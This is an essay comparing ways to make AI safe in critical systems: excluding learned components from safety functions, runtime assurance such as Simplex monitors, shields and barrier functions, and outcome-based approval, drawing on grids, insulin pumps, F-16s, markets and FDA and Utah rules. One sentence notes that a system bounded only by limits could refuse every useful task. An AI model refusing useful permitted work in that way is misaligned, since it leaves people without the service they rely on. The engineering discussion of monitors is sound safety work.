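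Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, whose main financial entries are credit scoring of people and the pricing of life and health insurance. Trading firms must instead follow MiFID II, the EU's financial markets rules, which require testing, order limits and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These rules apply whether or not a program uses AI.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption could leave a large gap in the rules' coverage of power grids, where equipment often stays in service for decades.

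### When advice becomes control

Keeping learned components out of safety functions requires a clear boundary between those functions and everything else. Critics can reply that an advisory system may end up making the decision. Braband and Schäbe suggest that assistance systems normally need no safety integrity level (SIL) if a human can always override them. But a dispatcher with half a minute to choose which customers to cut off will probably accept the recommendation on the screen, because there is no time to work out another.

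Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, take care to keep AI in an advisory role. They designed a tool for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can burn at concentrations as low as 4% in air. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. The tool estimates the size of a leak from early readings, then forecasts where the gas will build up and gives the certainty of that forecast. Operators can act on the forecast, while a separate shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches the flammable limit.

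Flehmig and colleagues place the tool at Level D, which would mean it can't affect the safety function. But the tool is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. TR 5469's example for Level C is AI that raises or lowers how often a safety system has to act, so Level C seems to fit at least as well. If operators came to trust the forecasts and ignored a small leak because the map looked harmless, the shutdown system would have to act more often. The tool and the shutdown system also use the same sensors in this design, so a reassuring forecast isn't independent evidence that the sensors are right.

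Advice can also do harm without any emergency. CISA and ASD's ACSC present a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list for wrong predictions is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A missed failure seems worse, especially if the maintenance team has stopped inspecting generators that the model rates as healthy.

Defenders of exclusion can answer that engineers should set the SIL of the shutdown function as if the advice didn't exist. Good advice then makes the plant safer than the calculation assumed, and if the advice is bad, the shutdown function can still handle the hazards it was built for. I don't think they should extend this approach to every control room. It works for the hydrogen valves because closing them is safe, but it gives little protection where the advice itself is the main defence, such as when a dispatcher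 has to decide which customers to disconnect.

### AI inside purchased equipment

An owner can't keep AI out of a safety function without knowing it is there. Vendors increasingly build AI into OT devices, including models that predict grid frequency, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect future devices to use AI to modify control as well.

The agencies advise owners to demand contract terms that include a list of software components, where any models run, and how the vendor uses operational data. Owners should also be able to turn AI features off, and vendors should tell them about signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These terms are sensible, but a small utility may struggle to get them from a large supplier. A component list shows only that a device contains a model, so the owner still has to find out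 whether a protective function uses the model's output.

This is more a problem of enforcement than a flaw in the principle. An independent assessor could refuse to approve a safety function until the vendor shows that no learned component can influence it. The assessor would also have to review software updates, since a device with no learned components when it is assessed may have some a year later.

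### The benefits that exclusion gives up

Some hazards are hard to detect with a simple rule. For example, a camera might show a person too close to a machine, but conventional safety controllers can't reliably interpret images. If a learned component would catch most of these cases and nothing else would catch any, leaving it out leads to avoidable deaths.

A partial answer is to add the AI as an extra layer without relying on it. In the pressure vessel example, suppose a learned warning system lets operators prevent half of the dangerous pressure rises. The shutdown function then has to act once in 20 years instead of once in 10, and the expected time between bursts doubles to 100,000 years. The owner keeps the shutdown function at its original SIL, so if the warning system stops working, the risk returns to the level the owner had accepted before. TR 5469 allows for this kind of use at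 Level C. This approach helps less with the camera, which has no conventional layer underneath. An extra layer that acts by itself can also do harm, for example if a false alarm makes it disconnect healthy power lines.

Simple safety functions can also be wrong. The relay on the Sammis–Star line followed its rule and helped spread the 2003 blackout, and Spain's load shedding responded to a power shortage when the danger was high voltage. Supporters of keeping learned components out could fairly reply that the European panel's remedies for Spain were better but still simple rules, such as switching reactors automatically. Engineers could write those rules because they could see exactly what the old ones had done.

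Pacemakers are a harder case. Keeping learned components out of safety functions assumes that engineers can separate ordinary control from a function that brings the system to a safe state, but a patient who depends on pacing has no such state. Boston Scientific's backup, Safety Mode, was simple and separate, and it still withheld pacing from some patients. Keeping learned components out of the pacing cycle is reasonable while fixed rules work well, but it doesn't make the backup safe.

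This view is easier to apply to trading, because a separate program can enforce a short rule that limits a firm's total position. The limit works the same way whether the orders come from a person, an old program like Power Peg or a learned model. It must be able to block orders, which Knight's limit could not do.

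## The case for letting AI act within checked limits

Runtime assurance checks a controller's actions while it runs and switches to a verified fallback before the controller crosses a limit. Its supporters argue that even an unproven controller could safely run an aircraft, power grid or medical device if a simple, proven mechanism bounds what it can do. The same idea lets a firm use a trading program that nobody has proved safe, as long as a limit can block its orders.

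Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that an AI can find a safe action faster than any person but "must never decide what counts as safe". They are describing their own company's product. They claim that guidance for nuclear power, aviation and national security now requires this division of authority, but that overstates the agreement, since the documents they list include a proposed rule, a standard still in development and research papers.

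Both this view and the case for exclusion keep the learned component out of the final check. Supporters of exclusion mostly want AI to forecast and advise before that check, while supporters of runtime assurance would let it switch power lines or adjust doses directly, often close to the limit. They also see a practical advantage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety proof covers the checking mechanism and not the AI, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the model.

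### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check shows whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

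Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which asks whether the simple controller could still cope after the command. One cycle goes like this:

1. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could recover from that state, the action goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
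4. If the fallback might not be able to recover, the monitor rejects the action and the fallback takes control.
5. The advanced controller regains control once the system is back within its limits or, in stricter designs, after a further condition such as a reset by a person.

The fallback needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't have to do everything the AI does. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second, simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the simpler one can handle.

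The advanced controller can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe however often they press it.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the fallback and the fallback acts on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback and the monitor must both run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller.

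### When to switch

A system can still be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Engineers therefore distinguish allowed states, which satisfy every safety limit now, from recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of allowed states that the system will not leave if the fallback takes over in any of them. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the system leaves this set, which is usually well before it reaches a safety limit.

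Suppose an AI controls the flow on a power line. The line's loading can rise by at most 2 percentage points a second, and the fallback needs 5 seconds to stop the rise. The loading could climb another 10 points in that time, so the fallback must take over by 90% of the limit. If the monitor also needs a second to detect the problem, the switch has to come at 88%. In general:

switching point = 100% − fastest rise × (detection delay + time the fallback needs)

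Real systems have many variables, so engineers often can't calculate the full set of recoverable states beforehand. They can instead have the system simulate the fallback from the predicted state, several times a second if necessary, and check that it would end in a safe state. This takes more computing power during operation, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

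The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works this way, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It keeps predicting the path an F-16 would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and performs that manoeuvre if the path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

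### Shielding and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the advanced controller completely when it switches. Two related methods leave it partly in charge.

In shielding, the learned controller proposes each action, and a shield lets it through or substitutes a safer one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate a shield automatically from a formal statement of the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works internally.

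A control barrier function limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. They then require every action to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* · *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *a* is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but never by more than a fixed fraction of itself per second. The system must use up the margin more slowly as it shrinks, so it can approach the edge without crossing it.

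For the power line, let *h* be the number of percentage points left before the limit, with *a* set to 0.1 per second.

| Loading | Margin *h* | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 2 points a second |
| 90% | 10 points | 1 point a second |
| 95% | 5 points | 0.5 points a second |
| 99% | 1 point | 0.1 points a second |

Below 80% the condition has no effect, because the loading can't rise faster than 2 points a second. A larger *a* would leave the AI unrestricted for longer and then restrict it more abruptly. The table assumes that the equipment responds at once. With the five-second lag from the earlier example, *h* would have to reach zero well before 100%. At least one available action must also satisfy the condition at all times, and according to Hobbs and colleagues the key challenge is to find a large region where this is true.

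*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system based on barrier functions on a modified F-16. The system blends the pilot's commands with a preset backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from a limit, and the backup's share grows as the aircraft gets closer. Every limit held in all 14 scenarios, flown over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position or g-force. This is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but there were too few scenarios to show a very low failure rate. The system was also tested only with a human pilot, although its designers intend it for AI as well.

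### Tests on simulated grids and patients

Tests with learned controllers have mostly used simulators. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained controllers on a small simulated grid and then forced a line out of service. A safety shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. The controller then did nothing for that step. The results below are averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

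| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled how long the ordinary learned controller survived, but average peak loading still exceeded the limit. This is probably because losing a line can itself cause an overload, and blocking further actions doesn't relieve it. In Simplex terms, the "do nothing" fallback could not recover from that state.

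The two-level controller, in which a learned policy picks from a short list of actions, did much better and hardly needed the shield. Malik didn't report how it did in this test without the shield, so the shield's contribution is unclear. On a larger grid, with no forced outage, even the ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a shield. These results need confirmation, especially since the paper still contains a drafting note about replacing missing figures.

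Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran a more thorough test on insulin dosing in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits, each on a single simulated patient per group, and tested them on nine other simulated patients for each type of diabetes. One algorithm did badly on all the patients. The other seven kept the training patients' glucose in the target range 83% to 89% of the time, but this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients.

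Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and steers the controller away from doses likely to cause trouble. For type 2 patients with pumps, time in range rose from 79% to 93% with one algorithm. Gains were smaller in type 1 diabetes, and two algorithms did very slightly worse. Among type 2 patients without pumps, time in range improved with all eight algorithms, but glucose levels swung more widely with three of them.

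A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often did worse than no shield at all. It responded to high glucose with large doses of insulin, which pushed the level too low. It then recommended food, and the level rose sharply again. A simple check is therefore not necessarily safe. The Simplex argument requires a fallback that engineers have shown to work, and a few plausible rules don't meet that requirement.

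The predictive shield doesn't meet it either. It relies on a learned model of the patient, and it makes risky doses less likely without ruling them out. It turns its predictions off when glucose is between 60 and 80 milligrams per decilitre, where it is getting dangerously low, because small errors would make the shield overreact. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the risk of low glucose, but the proof assumes that the predictions are accurate enough and applies only to doses the shield permits. The experiment is a good reason to add such a check to a learned controller, but not to rely on the check alone.

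### Limits and halts in financial markets

Markets have used checks like these for years, at several levels.

| Check | Applied by | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits, SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers | Set by each broker | Blocks the order |
| Kill function, EU rules known as RTS 6 | Trading firms | Decided by the firm | Cancels all unexecuted orders |
| US price bands | Exchanges | For most large companies' shares, 5% above or below the recent average price | Prevents trades outside the band, and pauses trading for 5 minutes if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
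| US market-wide circuit breakers | Exchanges | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | Halts trading for 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer's total, or the broker's own, over a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Both checks work much like a shield, stopping a bad order before it reaches the market.

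RTS 6 also requires trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The kill function is a weaker fallback than its name suggests because the firm still holds its existing positions after using it.

Researchers still disagree about whether trading halts calm a market or hasten selling. A halt gives people time to check the news and find buyers. But traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in a theoretical model that as a market nears the threshold for a halt, a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

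China's experience in January 2016 fits that prediction. The country's new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, share prices hit the first threshold, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly.

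The US thresholds are further apart. The first halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market never reached the second. It closed more than 7% lower on three of those days and about 5% lower on the other. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Still, the two episodes together suggest that the spacing of the thresholds matters a great deal.

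Halting trading in individual securities can itself cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the US price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, most of them in exchange-traded funds. Traders struggled to value funds while some of the shares those funds held weren't trading.

### Wrong sensors and wrong models

A monitor can only act on what it measures. If the sensor in the power line example reads 4 points too low, the monitor switches at a true loading of 94% instead of 90%, and the line can reach 104%. A learned pacemaker controller would have the same problem, because even a fixed backup timer would depend on the lead to sense heartbeats.

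Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16 system guards against faulty inputs. A failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and doesn't intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed. However, this leaves the pilot unprotected until the fault clears. Separate sensors for the monitor would help more, provided they don't fail for the same reason.

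The monitor's model of the process can also be wrong. If the loading can actually rise by 3 points a second, switching at 90% lets it reach 105%. Spain's automatic load shedding failed for a similar reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* accepts that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and argues that this is unavoidable.

Engineers can reply that an imperfect model is good enough if it is cautious. They can assume the worst plausible disturbance, a rise of 3 points a second, and set the limit at 85%. This works well for disturbances that someone has anticipated.

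A fallback can also be wrong, as Boston Scientific's Safety Mode was for some patients. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's commands as it runs, so the fallback doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. In one case study, the system provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the runtime checks, which in turn depend on the model they use.

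Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and recommend keeping the monitor and the switching rule simple enough to verify separately. Because runtime assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail, they advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job.

### What the margins cost

A line that switches to its fallback at 88% gives up 12% of its capacity, even on days when nothing goes wrong. The operator may have to run a more expensive power station to make up the difference. Owners then have a reason to shrink the margin or turn the monitor off.

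The F-16 system's designers made doing no harm their first priority, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. To set the timing, the designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The system normally waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain for a successful recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

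The margin can be smaller without adding risk if detection is faster, the fallback is quicker, or engineers know more about which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that a switching rule is only as good as the description of those states. If engineers can't calculate the exact set, they have to use a smaller one that they know is safe, which gives the AI less room to act than it could safely have.

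### Actions that are harmful only in combination

Insulin keeps working for hours, so a dose that suits a patient's current glucose level can be dangerous if two earlier doses are still taking effect. This problem is known as insulin stacking. A shield that checks each dose only against the current reading would approve all three. Similarly, a limit of $1 million per order in a market would allow a thousand orders of $10,000 each, which together commit $10 million.

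Within one system, checks can cover the combined effect of an AI's actions as well as each action. Kwon and colleagues' shield predicts the combined effect of past and proposed doses, and Rule 15c3-5 covers a customer's total exposure. This works less well when systems have different owners, since no single firm's monitor could have predicted the Flash Crash. Market-wide trading halts exist partly for this reason, but they take effect only after prices have moved.

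### Harms with no measurable boundary

Every method so far needs a quantity to measure and a limit on that quantity. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out that limits alone permit a system that refuses every useful task. A grid controller could avoid overloading any line by disconnecting the customers, so the specification must also include what the system must be able to do.

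Some harms can be measured once someone thinks of them. In Arnold and Toner's story, a limit on how often the turbines could ramp up and down might have prevented the blackouts. Other harms, such as collusion among trading algorithms that learn, have no clear boundary.

Supporters can fairly reply that the worst physical failures usually involve something measurable, such as a line's loading or a patient's glucose. Their case is strongest when AI controls equipment directly and engineers understand the physics well, and much weaker when a language model advises people. If a dispatcher reads in the model's output that a damaged line is ready for service, the dispatcher issues the command to reconnect it, and the model's false statement never passes through the monitor.

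## The case for judging AI by measured outcomes

Some people would judge an AI system by what happens to the patients or customers who depend on it, even if nobody can prove it safe. They compare it with present practice, in which doctors misread scans, patients miscalculate their own doses, and dispatchers miss warnings, sometimes with fatal results. If good measurements show that fewer people are harmed with the AI than without it, keeping it out also causes harm, and that harm counts as much as any the AI would cause.

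On this view, an explanation of how a system works is useful but not required. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because trials showed that it works, even though there is no settled account of how. Officials in Utah, where AI can now issue some prescriptions, also compare AI with the care people currently get. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who runs the state's Office of AI Policy, pointed to long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers.

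### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses are probably the best example for this view. Tandem's Control-IQ stops the background flow of insulin when it predicts low glucose and increases the flow when it predicts a level above 160 milligrams per decilitre. Above 180, it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. It makes a new prediction every five minutes, taking recent doses into account, so it can correct itself as later readings show their effect. Users still have to tell the pump about meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

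Trials usually measure "time in range", the share of the day a person's glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the pivotal trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or over, for six months. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia, and one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

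The control group also had pumps and glucose sensors, so the difference came from automating the doses. Later trials had similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven of them and found an average gain of almost 12 points.

The gain also seems to last outside trials. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covered more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 points and stayed there all year. Only about 1% of their readings were below 70. However, the analysis included only people with a full year of use, so the average excludes anyone who gave up on the system early.

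Newer studies compare automation with less advanced care. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, published in December 2025, describes a trial of two Medtronic pumps in 252 people aged 2 to 80. In those who started with poor control, automation lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. In the others, it reduced time spent below 70 by 4.8 points. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 points, or more than five hours a day. Some of these larger gains may come from the pump or the sensor, which many people in the comparison groups didn't have.

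These results are limited evidence about learned components, because most of these controllers use models and rules that engineers wrote. The one in *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, for example, uses model predictive control, which calculates the best next dose from a mathematical model of the patient. The insulin trials do show that researchers can fairly compare a dosing machine with present practice, using an outcome that matters to patients. They could test a learned controller the same way.

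### How the FDA decides what to allow

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices, which require very different amounts of evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, gives the numbers for 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by August 2024.

| Route | Intended for | Evidence | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to the older device, often without a clinical study | 877 |
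| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, often with clinical data | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers | The same assurance to a stricter standard, typically with clinical trials | 4 |

Brown and colleagues' trial supported Control-IQ's authorisation through the FDA's De Novo route in 2019. That authorisation created a new category of device, so later insulin controllers could use the 510(k) route by showing they were equivalent to Control-IQ.

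All three routes were designed for products that change slowly, but developers often want to retrain a learned component. A significant change would normally need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make certain changes without one, because the FDA has agreed to them in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version, which covers all three routes.

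Suppose a company sells a model that filters false alarms from heart monitors. Its plan might let the company retrain the model on recordings from new hospitals and then require it to test the new version on 5,000 recordings the model has never seen. The company could release the new version only if it keeps at least 99% of the real alarms and removes more false ones than the old version. The plan would not cover using the model to control a pacemaker, which would need a new submission.

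Such a plan makes updates faster and sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. But the test in this example measures accuracy on stored recordings. Judging the AI by outcomes would also mean checking whether patients do better after the update.

The FDA published a draft of its broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). An earlier agenda put the final version on the agency's second-priority list, but in October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the new fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

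The FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI medical devices in August 2026 and plans to draft guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of grading risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

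If most AI medical devices reach the market without a clinical study, recalls might show whether that causes problems. Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. About 43% of these events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7.

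Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device with a recall number as an event, so one fault could produce several events, and the total exaggerates the number of separate problems. Many of the devices were also new, so only early recalls could have happened yet. The study's survival analysis allows for this and still shows that recalls were concentrated early. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

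*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices in Hayes's figures, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

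The raw recall rate was about three times as high without a study, but adjusting for other differences between devices removed most of the gap (last column). Ren and colleagues estimated that not stating whether there was a study raised the recall rate by a factor of 1.39. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. They still counted this as evidence of higher risk because their threshold was an 80% probability of some increase.

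Their adjustment may also have hidden part of a real effect. The model is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, and it adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to more such problems, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes some of that harm from the estimate.

Neither study can show that missing validation causes recalls. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that he considers missing validation one of the most important drivers of recalls. This is plausible because a clinical study could catch a fault before release, but companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways that affect recalls. Both studies relied on public documents, so a company that ran a clinical study without publishing it could look the same as one that ran none. The two samples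 also overlap heavily, so the second study is only a partial check on the first.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A manufacturer may recall a scanner because of a loose cable that has nothing to do with its AI. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with a physical device had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. People are also more likely to notice a fault in a widely used device, and a careful company may recall a product that others would leave on sale.

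The lack of outcome data is a more direct problem for this view than the recalls. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a search for trials of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated just three devices for clinical effectiveness. For nearly all the others, nobody yet knows whether patients do better than under current practice. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring such studies before clearance, or letting a clearance lapse if the company doesn't produce confirming data.

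### Staged release in Utah

Another way to collect outcome data is to release a system to a few people under close supervision, then relax the supervision if it does well. Utah is trying this with AI from Nolla Health that diagnoses acne and prescribes treatments. The one-year pilot began in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

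The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the state's own rules, which differ in some details. In the first stage, two physicians must approve every prescription. The second stage has weekly reviews, and the third has monthly samples of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription, for example during pregnancy. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

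The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and only to adults without severe acne. These limits make the pilot a reasonable place to start, but its success would be little evidence that AI can safely prescribe riskier drugs. The state says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, pacemakers and power grids would be the last places to test AI.

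An older pilot in Utah lets AI from a company called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board asked for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. To reduce physician review, Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later raised this to 250 in each group of medications.

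The legal position is also unsettled because a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device and need FDA review. The FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescribing pilots, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Staged release limits how many people a common fault can hurt before someone notices it. But a danger that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear until the closest review had ended. The main test for moving to the next stage is agreement with physicians rather than good outcomes, so an AI would pass if it copied physicians' mistakes and could fail if it improved on their decisions. To find out whether the AI's patients do better, the state would need to compare their skin after a few months with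 that of similar patients who saw a doctor.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

The most serious objection to judging AI by outcomes is that a good average can hide the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose 100,000 people depend on a device and 10 of them die each year under present practice. With a new AI controller, 5 die in a normal year, but each year there is a 5% chance that a shared software fault kills 200 more. The expected number of deaths is then 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15 a year, so the AI is worse, even though in 19 years out of 20 half as many people would die as under present practice.

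Trials are usually too small to detect such harms. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* counted only eight cases of ketoacidosis across six trials with 519 participants, seven of them in the automated groups. The pooled estimate of the rate was 2.24 times as high with automation, with an interval from 1.13 to 4.42. That interval is surprisingly narrow for eight cases. If the groups had been the same size, a simple calculation from seven cases against one would give an interval from about 0.9 to 57. The trials are a good reason to keep watching for ketoacidosis, but they can't show whether automation changes the risk, or by how much.

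The same uncertainty applies to severe low blood sugar. In a trial of the iLet, an insulin pump that adapts its dosing to each user, 3 of 112 young people using it had a severe episode, compared with 1 of 53 receiving standard care. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* concludes that such small numbers limit what anyone can say about rare events.

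A fair comparison with present practice should also count every harmful event, whatever caused it, because patients receive the whole system. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that trials traced ketoacidosis to incorrect use or to failed infusion sets, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, and not to the algorithm. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which a participant had severe low blood sugar during the automated period while the algorithm wasn't running. Engineers still need to know the cause of each event so they can fix the right part.

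Supporters can reply that hospitals have never had to prove that their present practice is free of rare disasters either. They have relied on confusing pumps and tired staff for decades without a trial large enough to measure the worst outcomes. It would be inconsistent to reject a system that prevents common, measurable harm because of a disaster that may never happen. Monitoring after release can also cover far more people than a trial, as it did for 9,000 Control-IQ users.

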